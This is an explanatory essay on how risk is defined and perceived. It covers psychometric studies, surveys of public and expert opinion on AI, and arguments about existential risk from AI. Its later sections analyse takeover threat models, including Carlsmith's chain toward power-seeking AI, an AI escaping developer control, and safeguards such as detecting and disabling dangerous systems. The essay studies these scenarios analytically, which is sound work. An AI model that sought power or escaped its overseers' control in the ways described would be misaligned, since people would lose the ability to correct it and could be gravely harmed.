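In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began to study why the public and experts rank risks differently. In his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, Slovic reported how several groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while a group of professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The League members ranked X-rays twenty-second, and the risk assessors ranked them seventh.

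The method, which psychologists call the psychometric paradigm, has the following steps.

1. People rate the overall risk of each hazard on a list.
2. They also rate its characteristics, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether people can control it and whether it could kill many people at once.
3. The researchers look for characteristics that tend to go together, and combine them into a few factors.
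4. They check how well the factors predict the ratings of overall risk.

In a study of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, Slovic and his colleagues found two main factors. "Dread" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown" combines newness, delayed effects and harm that people cannot observe or that science does not yet understand. Nuclear reactor accidents score high on both factors, while bicycles score low. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. Experts' rankings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely than laypeople's did. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically novel and seen as hard to control, so on Slovic's account people could rate it as very risky without expecting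 many deaths.

Ignorance does not fully explain the gap. When asked to estimate yearly deaths, laypeople gave answers roughly similar to the technical estimates, but their risk ratings did not closely follow those answers. They apparently considered other things, such as whether a disaster could affect future generations.

These studies describe how people judge risk, but they do not by themselves define it. People would not dread a toxic gas they had never heard of, but it could still harm them. Slovic later concluded that risk itself is a social construction, although danger is real. His ratings don't establish this, because people can disagree even about things that don't depend on their judgment, such as the height of a mountain.

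Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, put reactions into a formula in the 1980s:

risk = hazard + outrage

Sandman used "hazard" to mean roughly what experts call risk, such as an expected number of deaths, whereas Kaplan and Garrick used it to mean a source of harm. "Outrage" is everything else that upsets people about a danger, including whether somebody imposed it on them, whether it is fair and whether they trust the people in charge. Sandman wanted companies and officials to take outrage as seriously as deaths. This is useful advice for a manager whose factory worries its neighbours. The neighbours may have good reasons for their anger that a death rate doesn't measure.

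Sandman's formula doesn't work well as a definition. Hazard and outrage have no common unit, and because he adds them, outrage can produce a risk when the hazard is zero. A village furious about a harmless mast would face a risk from it. A factory could also reduce the risk from a leaking tank by apologising, without repairing it. The formula handles the unperceived gas better, since the hazard remains when outrage is zero.

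People can give some harms extra weight without this difficulty by multiplying instead of adding:

weighted loss = p₁w₁d₁ + p₂w₂d₂ + … + pₙwₙdₙ

The weight that people give to a kind of harm is w, and p and d are its probability and damage. In the earlier example, the dosing chatbot injured 5 children a year. Suppose that parents' own measuring mistakes injure 8. If people regard an injury from a company's product as twice as bad as one from a parent's mistake, the chatbot counts for 5 × 2 = 10 and the mistakes for 8. The weight is a judgement about severity, so people who rank the chatbot higher haven't made a factual error. But if the chatbot has no users, its probability of injuring anyone is zero, so the risk is zero whatever the weight.

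Fear itself can also cause harm. A parent who wrongly believes that a medicine is poisonous may not give it to a sick child. The belief is the hazard, and the untreated illness is the harm. An assessor can include this in an ordinary risk estimate without treating the medicine as poisonous.

### Whether perception makes something a risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people cannot attend to every danger, so each society selects some and ignores others. They thought the selection depends on how people live together and whom they want to blame. One of their examples was the Lele of what was then Zaire, who suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they connected with moral wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky explained the American environmental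 movement of their time in the same way, arguing that egalitarian groups, which distrust large institutions, tend to choose dangers for which those institutions are to blame.

This explains why some dangers get attention, but it doesn't imply that the others are harmless. Douglas later wrote that she was not questioning whether the dangers were real. A stronger constructivist could say that a danger is not a *risk* until a society recognises it as something to manage. The problem with that view is that workers at the nickel refinery in South Wales were developing cancer before anybody had noticed the pattern, and the constructivist would have to say that they were in danger but not yet at risk. This is partly a choice of words, but an inconvenient one, because nobody could then say that the company had overlooked a risk. And if recognition were also sufficient, witchcraft would have been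 a risk in any village that tried to control it.

The sociologist Eugene Rosa defended the opposite view in 1998. He defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value, including people, is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Under this definition, the refinery workers faced a risk whether or not anyone knew, and the villagers faced none from witchcraft. The definition still depends on what people value, and Rosa accepted that what people can know about risks depends on their methods and culture. The broad definition used in climate work is very similar.

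Rosa's definition doesn't specify who has to be uncertain. The man with the rattlesnake felt sure that his mailbox was safe. If the uncertainty has to be in somebody's mind, risk depends on perception again. If it is a feature of the world, the definition needs to explain what makes an outcome uncertain apart from anyone's ignorance. Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn also objected in 2009 that if risk is a state of the world, nobody can call it high or low without adding something to the definition. Adding a probability would make this possible, but if the probability is a degree of belief, it depends on evidence, and Rosa's realism would then apply to the danger but not to its estimated size.

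Hansson argues that a claim of risk combines fact and value judgement, so it is a mistake to treat risk as purely one or the other. Whether a virus can spread through the air is a matter of fact, but whether its effects are bad, and how bad they are compared with other effects, is a value judgement. His view gives sensible answers in both test cases. An unnoticed gas is a risk because it can still damage people's interests. Witchcraft is not a risk, however much people hate the thought of it, because the factual part is missing.

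Value judgements affect even apparently factual numbers, such as the probability of a catastrophe. In MIT's recent survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations added no new safeguards. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of privacy. The probabilities would have been lower if the researchers had counted only deaths. A reader who accepts all the experts' forecasts, but doesn't consider every one of these outcomes a catastrophe, could therefore disagree that the chance of a catastrophe is at least 10%.

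### What surveys about AI measure

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied the psychometric method to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, where a negative likelihood means people leaned towards "will not happen".

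| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| supervises our private life | 61.1 | 55.6 | 64.7 | 67.1 |

Both groups rated the personal risk from AI supervising their private lives higher than the personal risk from AI destroying humanity. They can hardly have thought supervision would be worse, so many of them were probably allowing for likelihood when they rated risk, though the question didn't tell them whether to do so. The groups' ratings for the destruction of humanity differed by 56 points on likelihood but only 12 points on personal risk. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their averages are imprecise.

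Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risks and benefits affected people's overall opinion of AI. Benefits had about three times as much influence as risks among the experts and about twice as much among the public. The public saw more risk in AI and also gave risk more weight relative to benefits, which are separate reasons for a worse opinion of it.

Other surveys have found a similar gap. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025. They found that 46% of the practitioners and 83% of the public thought AI was having a negative effect on society. They recruited people through email lists, social media and a survey exchange, so neither group is representative. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. *AI experts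 are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 51% of the adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) put the public figure at 52%, compared with 50% a year earlier, a change within the margin of error. None of these questions was about the probability of a particular harm.

The answer also depends heavily on whom researchers ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. People who attend such an event have often worried about the subject already, and the questions were worded slightly differently.

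Experts' worries don't always match their own assessments either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full paper on the survey of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. The paper suggests that some risks outside an expert's field may come to mind more easily, or that the severity scale did not capture something the experts cared about. The comparison is imperfect because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose their top concerns from all 24.

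Two American polls in September 2026 asked about AI and human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it. When a poll for Politico asked 2,064 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's total of 63%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably be very concerned and also call the risk moderate, so neither total shows that most Americans expect extinction.

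Political differences offer a rough test of Douglas and Wildavsky's theory. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If everyone had reacted in the same way to the same new evidence, concern should have changed in both groups. Perhaps liberals have come to associate AI with companies they distrust, as the theory would predict, but they may also have read different news from conservatives. In the Politico poll, which asked about likelihood, 72% of voters on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk. That 11-point gap is smaller than the 17-point gap in YouGov's 2026 results, but the polls divided people differently and asked different questions.

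### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

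In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" various problems. They later realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the final experiment, with 4,800 Americans, participants thought immediate harms were considerably more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of both about equally.

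The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was not quite significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the final experiment, the estimated change was a small increase of 0.11.

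This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. It doesn't settle whether extinction stories take parliamentary time, newspaper space or research money away from those harms, since these are much more limited than the number of things a person can worry about. Participants also saw the headlines only once, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public engagement in AI governance, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

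### Public concern as evidence

Widespread concern can be evidence about values. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86% of adults said yes. Lawmakers can learn something from this about how the public weighs safety against speed, and people don't need technical knowledge to have a preference between the two. A risk assessor who assumed that the public cared only about the expected number of deaths would use the wrong weights.

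Concern is weaker evidence about likelihood, and its strength depends on what the concerned people know. Parents who have seen a chatbot give wrong doses know something that its developer may not. But if a million people fear extinction because they read about Hubinger's estimate, their fear adds almost nothing to the evidence behind it. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines took only minutes to change people's estimates of what AI could do, while AI itself stayed the same. The new estimates could still be right, since headlines can contain true information, but a rise in public concern is not by itself a sign that the danger has grown.

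Concern doesn't supply a missing pathway either. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents doing it, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. These answers show which source of harm people fear more, but not the steps by which it would cause harm. Xing could make the same objection to them as to Hubinger's 10%. To find a pathway, researchers would have to ask the worried parents what the chatbot told them, whether they followed the advice and what happened to the child.

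## Catastrophic and existential harm from AI

Hubinger's estimate and Larsen's story both concern the death of everyone on Earth. A definition of risk is harder to apply to harm on that scale than to a burst pipe or an overdose, because a tiny change in the probability changes the expected loss by thousands of lives, and nobody can check the probability against experience.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

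People use "catastrophic" loosely. In MIT's survey of experts, a large enough financial loss counted as catastrophic, while *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses "catastrophe" only for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers call that an existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is a risk of one. Humanity can recover from other catastrophes, but not from an existential one. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, but the population eventually recovered.

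The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's definition is similar, and his examples include an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent dictatorship.

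Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why existential catastrophe should not be defined as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually because the universe will become unable to support life, so only early extinction is a catastrophe. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be one if our descendants evolve into an equally intelligent and sentient species. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction also leaves out permanent dictatorship. Philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. It is enormously bad if the value of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, but less clearly so if only effects on particular people matter.

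Greaves therefore considers definitions based on lost value. One defines an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could be certain at the time that an event qualified, because a dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after twenty years. Oddly, helping a stranger across the road could also qualify, since it can change who is born later and might happen to lead to a permanent dictatorship a century on. Greaves thinks this may be acceptable, but also considers defining the catastrophe by the loss of *expected* value, which depends on what the evidence makes likely. Probability is then needed twice, first to decide whether a possible event is an existential catastrophe and again to estimate its risk.

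Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four outcomes that people often combine: extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, and a loss of political control to AI systems that still leave people free in private. They count all but the last as failures to survive. Two people who agree about everything AI will do could still give different values of p(doom) if only one of them counts the loss of political control as doom.

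### Expected deaths when everyone could die

About 8 billion people are alive today, so an extinction probability of one in a million a year means 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a probability of one in 100,000 means 80,000. An assessor who cannot tell which probability is right is therefore left with estimates that differ by 72,000 expected deaths a year.

No historical record of AI could tell them apart. Under the rule used earlier for the residual category, an analyst would need about 300,000 years without an extinction to be 95% confident that the frequency is below one in 100,000 per year, and 3 million years for one in a million. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the record is some evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids, but advanced AI was absent for nearly all of it.

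Expected loss handles this badly because it multiplies a guess by 8 billion. The second-level definition at least shows the uncertainty. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the yearly probability is one in a million, and gives the remaining 10% to a probability of one in 1,000. The average is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001009

which means about 807,000 expected deaths a year. Only 7,200 of them come from the figure that the analyst thinks is probably right. A critic who got the analyst to drop the higher figure would reduce the expected loss by 99%, although the two of them would have agreed from the start about what was most likely.

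A risk curve also distinguishes between risks that have the same average. An industry that kills 8,000 people every year and a technology that has a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone would both have an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year.

| | Probability of at least 1 death | At least 8,000 | At least 1 million | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
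| Technology | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The curve shows that only the technology could end humanity, which the average hides. An insurer can spread the losses from many warehouses, but nobody can spread the loss of humanity because there is only one human population. The curve doesn't justify the one in a million probability, though, and would look just as authoritative if drawn at one in 100,000. The damage axis also stops at 8 billion people. If it included a trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, even a one in a billion chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Whether to include them is the question about value that Greaves leaves open.

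Definitions of risk without a probability are almost useless for comparing extinction scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick's hazard pairs assign the same damage to every such scenario, so they rank Larsen's virus and a giant meteorite equally. Aven's approach is more useful because it records both the probability and the knowledge behind it, and nearly all the disagreement about these scenarios is about that knowledge.

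### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known demand for a pathway in 2023. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He also suspected that people who argue about the distant future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is much easier to describe destruction than to explain how a changed society would hold together. He did not think that stopping AI was safe either, because the world was becoming less stable anyway and AI might help with other dangers.

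In May 2023, Tyler Cowen discussed AI risk on the podcast EconTalk, in an episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). According to the extracts in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he had asked well-informed people for a model of how the world was supposed to end, and found that nobody had made one. He said that there were many models of epidemics and climate change, which people could test against data and reject if they disliked the assumptions.

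Cowen was asking for a pathway with numbers and for evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already published such a pathway in 2021, as a chain of six probabilities. But Carlsmith had chosen the probabilities by judgement, so Cowen could reasonably reply that nobody had tested them. Later models only partly help. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into a model in which readers can enter their own assumptions. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs economic growth against existential risk. Its calculation takes the probability of extinction as an input, so it can help someone decide how much risk to accept, but not estimate how large the risk is.

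A commenter on the version of Cowen's challenge posted on the forum LessWrong questions whether it is fair to require testable models. The commenter argues that ten million years ago, nobody could have modelled the danger that the descendants of apes posed to ground sloths. Apes and sloths lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed an ape, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who worried would have had to speculate that the apes' descendants would invent weapons. This is a good example of a real danger that no data would have revealed, but the commenter chose it knowing how it ended. Someone could have told equally speculative stories about thousands of other pairs of species, and most would have been false.

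### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen's essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and they would not find this reassuring.

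Alexander considers several ways to repair Cowen's argument. Cowen may have meant that things rarely wipe out humanity, so the estimated chance of extinction should start low. Humans have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone. But Alexander argues that each time a more intelligent human species has arisen, it has wiped out the one before, and using those cases instead would put the chance near 100%. Neither comparison is obviously right. Choosing between them is again a choice of prior, which an uneventful record does not settle.

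Or Cowen may have meant that extinction is just one possibility among many. Alexander replies that the number of possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but thinking of more possibilities would not make them any less likely to kill everyone.

Cowen's argument is weakest here, because every specific scenario can be unlikely while the category that contains them is likely. If AI could kill everyone in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the total would be 10%, which is Hubinger's lower limit. Cowen could fairly point out that the good outcomes also consist of many unlikely scenarios. But then his agnosticism is a reason to distrust high and low estimates equally, so it doesn't support calling extinction a "distant possibility".

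Alexander is less convincing about what to do instead. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. But suppose people are totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or leave everyone free. Giving each outcome 50% adds up to 150%. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is the same objection he made to counting scenarios. He estimated the chance of extinction at 33% at the time, but he doesn't explain in the essay how he reached that number.

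The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* reports that Cowen has since joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and others in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The statement predicts great wealth and lost jobs, so a person can agree with it and still want a model of how the world would end.

### Whether governments should use the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who publish as AI as Normal Technology, focus more on where the probabilities come from than on causal pathways. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no good theory behind it. Scientists do have such a theory for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of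 larger ones, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has an equivalent relationship for technology and government.

That leaves judgement, and expert judgements differ widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. Multiplied by today's population, these come to 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. Even the lower figure could justify very expensive precautions, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters that both estimates may be far too high.

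Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's track record can help in judging forecasts of very rare dangers. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1% will greatly exaggerate such dangers. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that reliably telling this forecaster from one who always reports the true probability would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

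This depends on which events the forecasters predict. Suppose the second forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events that really had a one in a million chance. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. A few hundred forecasts of very rare events could therefore expose the exaggeration. But skill at forecasting rare floods might not carry over to AI, so the absence of comparable cases is the more serious problem.

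Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should not restrict AI based on these estimates. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom must give them a reason they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so governments should ask whether a policy would be good enough in that case too. Another pointed out that nobody knows which assumptions about human behaviour lie behind a p(doom). Astronomers can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody deflects it, but AI has no equally clear case without precautions, because everyone who builds it also tries to make it do what they want. It is unclear whether Hubinger's 10% accounts for the safeguards that people would adopt in response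 to hearing it.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor defended a similar position in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They accept that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, but think restrictions based on harms nobody has yet demonstrated need a stronger justification than other policies do. For biological attacks, they recommend acting on the steps that come after an attacker gets advice. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. These checks would not work against an AI that had found a method nobody had imagined.

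The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that *AI as Normal Technology* labels some dangers "speculative" and then gives them low priority. The objection is reasonable if the label covers every danger without a track record, because an existential catastrophe can never have one. Another critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, names biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Both sides can describe that pathway, so they disagree mainly about its probability and the remedies.

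### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky answer the question of how exactly AI would kill everyone by comparing humanity to someone who plays chess against a far stronger opponent. That person can confidently expect to lose without knowing which moves the opponent will make. Anyone who could predict all the moves would be just as good a player.

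1. People build an AI that is far better than humans at getting what it wants in the real world.
2. What it wants is incompatible with human survival.
3. It starts with enough access and resources to act.
4. A far more capable opponent nearly always wins, whichever moves it chooses.
5. So humanity loses.

Chess is good evidence for the fourth step, at least within chess. Under the usual rating system, a player who is rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score of

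1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Nobody needs to name a move to use the formula. But it comes from an enormous record of games, just as Snow's conclusion about cholera came from a record of deaths. Nobody has a record of wars between humanity and a superhuman AI.

Chess also has fixed rules and equal armies. The best player in the world, left with only a king, can at best draw against a beginner who has a king and a queen. An AI might understand the world better than any human and still lack factories, money or control of weapons. It could perhaps persuade or pay people to supply them, but the rules of chess give no evidence for that. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This often-quoted definition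 makes the problem easy to miss, because an AI that was superhuman in this sense would nearly always succeed by definition, while one that was superhuman at programming might not.

The first two steps are also easier in chess. The players' ratings show the gap between them, and everyone knows that the opponent is trying to win. With AI, people mainly dispute how large the gap is and whether its goals conflict with ours. People can also decline to play by not building the system.

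The analogy still answers the objection that no weapon has been named. If a critic accepts the first three steps, that omission is a poor reason to expect humanity to survive. The evidence Xing wants would have to be about those three steps, and researchers can collect some of it by testing what AI systems can do and whether they pursue goals nobody gave them, and by checking how much access companies allow them. Soares therefore offers a pathway with detailed early steps but an unspecified final one.

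### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes more of the causal pathway and gives a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make and follow plans | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 0.80 | 0.52 |
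| Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiplied to about 5%. In 2022, he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%. Even without a new theory, raising only the probability that safe systems are much harder to build, from 0.40 to 0.80, would have doubled the original result. Lowering all six probabilities by a fifth, a modest disagreement about any one of them, would give about 1.3%.

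Splitting a step should leave the total probability unchanged. If the chance of a permanent loss of power is 0.40, an analyst could divide it into two steps of about 0.63 each and get the same result. But people who consider one small step at a time may be reluctant to give it a probability close to 1, so the total falls with each added step. Ten steps at 0.8 give a total of 11%, and twenty give about 1%. A sceptic can therefore make almost any conclusion look improbable by adding steps. Some of those steps may also be unnecessary, since an AI doesn't have to steal money if a company has already given it a budget.

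In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates accounts for uncertainty in the probability of each step and reaches a best estimate of about 1.6%. The essay also argues that an average can mislead when these probabilities are very uncertain. Suppose there are three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so the average total is 0.5³ = 12.5%. Of the eight possible combinations, only 90% at every step gives a higher total, 73%. The other seven give 8.1% or less. Someone who has to decide immediately may still use 12.5%, but learning more about the steps would be very valuable, because it would probably lower the estimate and might raise it to 73%.

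### Several ways to fail and several ways to survive

A chain like Carlsmith's covers only one type of catastrophe, and other pathways add to the total risk. In the earlier example, ten independent pathways at 1% each gave a total of about 10%, and a hundred would give 63%. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone in very many ways can therefore reach a high total from small probabilities, and a sceptic can reach a low one by adding steps to a chain.

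But pathways to an AI takeover are rarely independent. Suppose all ten begin with an AI escaping its developer's control, which has a 2% probability, and each then succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Every pathway still has a probability of 1%. The total is now

0.02 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.02

or about 2% instead of 10%. Inventing another ninety pathways of the same kind would hardly change this, because the total can't exceed the probability of the escape. It also explains why people such as Soares care so little about the last step. If an escaped AI has many ways to win, nearly all the useful evidence is about whether it escapes.

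Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could survive, rather than how AI could destroy it, and describe four ways. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or governments may ban it. If it does exist, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues think sceptics must therefore explain what they expect to save humanity, and that ruling out a significant risk would take unreasonable confidence.

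Whether the probability of destruction is significant depends on the threshold. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A sceptic who wants to lower it to 1% needs to be about 68% confident that each will hold if the earlier ones fail, which doesn't seem unreasonable. Lowering it to one in a million requires about 97% confidence in each, which is much harder to defend. The estimates also cover a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's covered only the period to 2070.

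Dependence between safeguards weakens the sceptic's argument because it raises the probability of destruction. Competition between countries could simultaneously prevent a ban, rush the work on an AI's goals and weaken the monitoring. If those three safeguards always fail together, with a probability of 50%, then the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, rather than the 6% that would result if they failed independently. A shared cause can therefore increase the total probability of catastrophe when it links safeguards, although it can reduce the total when it links pathways to catastrophe. An estimate of p(doom) is incomplete without an account of how its parts depend on one another, since this can change the result by a factor of four or more.

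### Sudden takeover and gradual collapse

In most of these arguments, humanity loses everything in one event. Ord's concept of existential catastrophe requires "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad in total. Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions through disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. These gradually weaken governments, markets and public trust, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

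Bales describes a similar pathway as a "polycrisis", in which AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms make one another much worse, and the result is bad enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales deliberately assumes that no single person, company or government comes to dominate the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI with unlimited ambitions. This pathway involves no superhuman opponent who wants humanity to lose, so the chess argument is irrelevant to it.

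Many of the individual harms are easy to document. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and researchers can measure how persuasive AI-written propaganda is. If Eric Xing asked for evidence of any of these harms, he could get it. Interactions between harms are much harder to document. Suppose a power cut causes 10 units of harm and a wave of false rumours causes 10, but false evacuation orders during a power cut raise the total to 50. Adding the two events separately gives 20, so an analyst who lists harms in a table needs another row for the combination to include the other 30. Ten kinds of harm have 45 possible pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so nobody can study them all.

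The gradual pathway also exposes a gap in the definitions of existential catastrophe. Suppose seventy disruptions happen one after another, and each destroys 1% of the remaining value of humanity's future. Together they destroy about half of it, because 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49. No single disruption destroys a large fraction, so none is an existential catastrophe by the definition Greaves discusses, unless the whole sequence counts as one event. People might blame the last shock because it came just before the collapse, even though it would have done little harm a few decades earlier.

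Kasirzadeh and Bales still have to show that the collapse would be permanent. Countries have recovered from famines, wars and the loss of much of their population. Recovery may be harder when the damage is worldwide and no unaffected neighbour can help, but permanence is the step with the least evidence, and a long record of smaller harms is not evidence for it. Bales claims only that the pathway is plausible enough to investigate, and compares this with NASA's practice of studying how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. Bales gives no probability for the pathway, so in Kaplan and Garrick's terms the polycrisis is a hazard rather than a risk.

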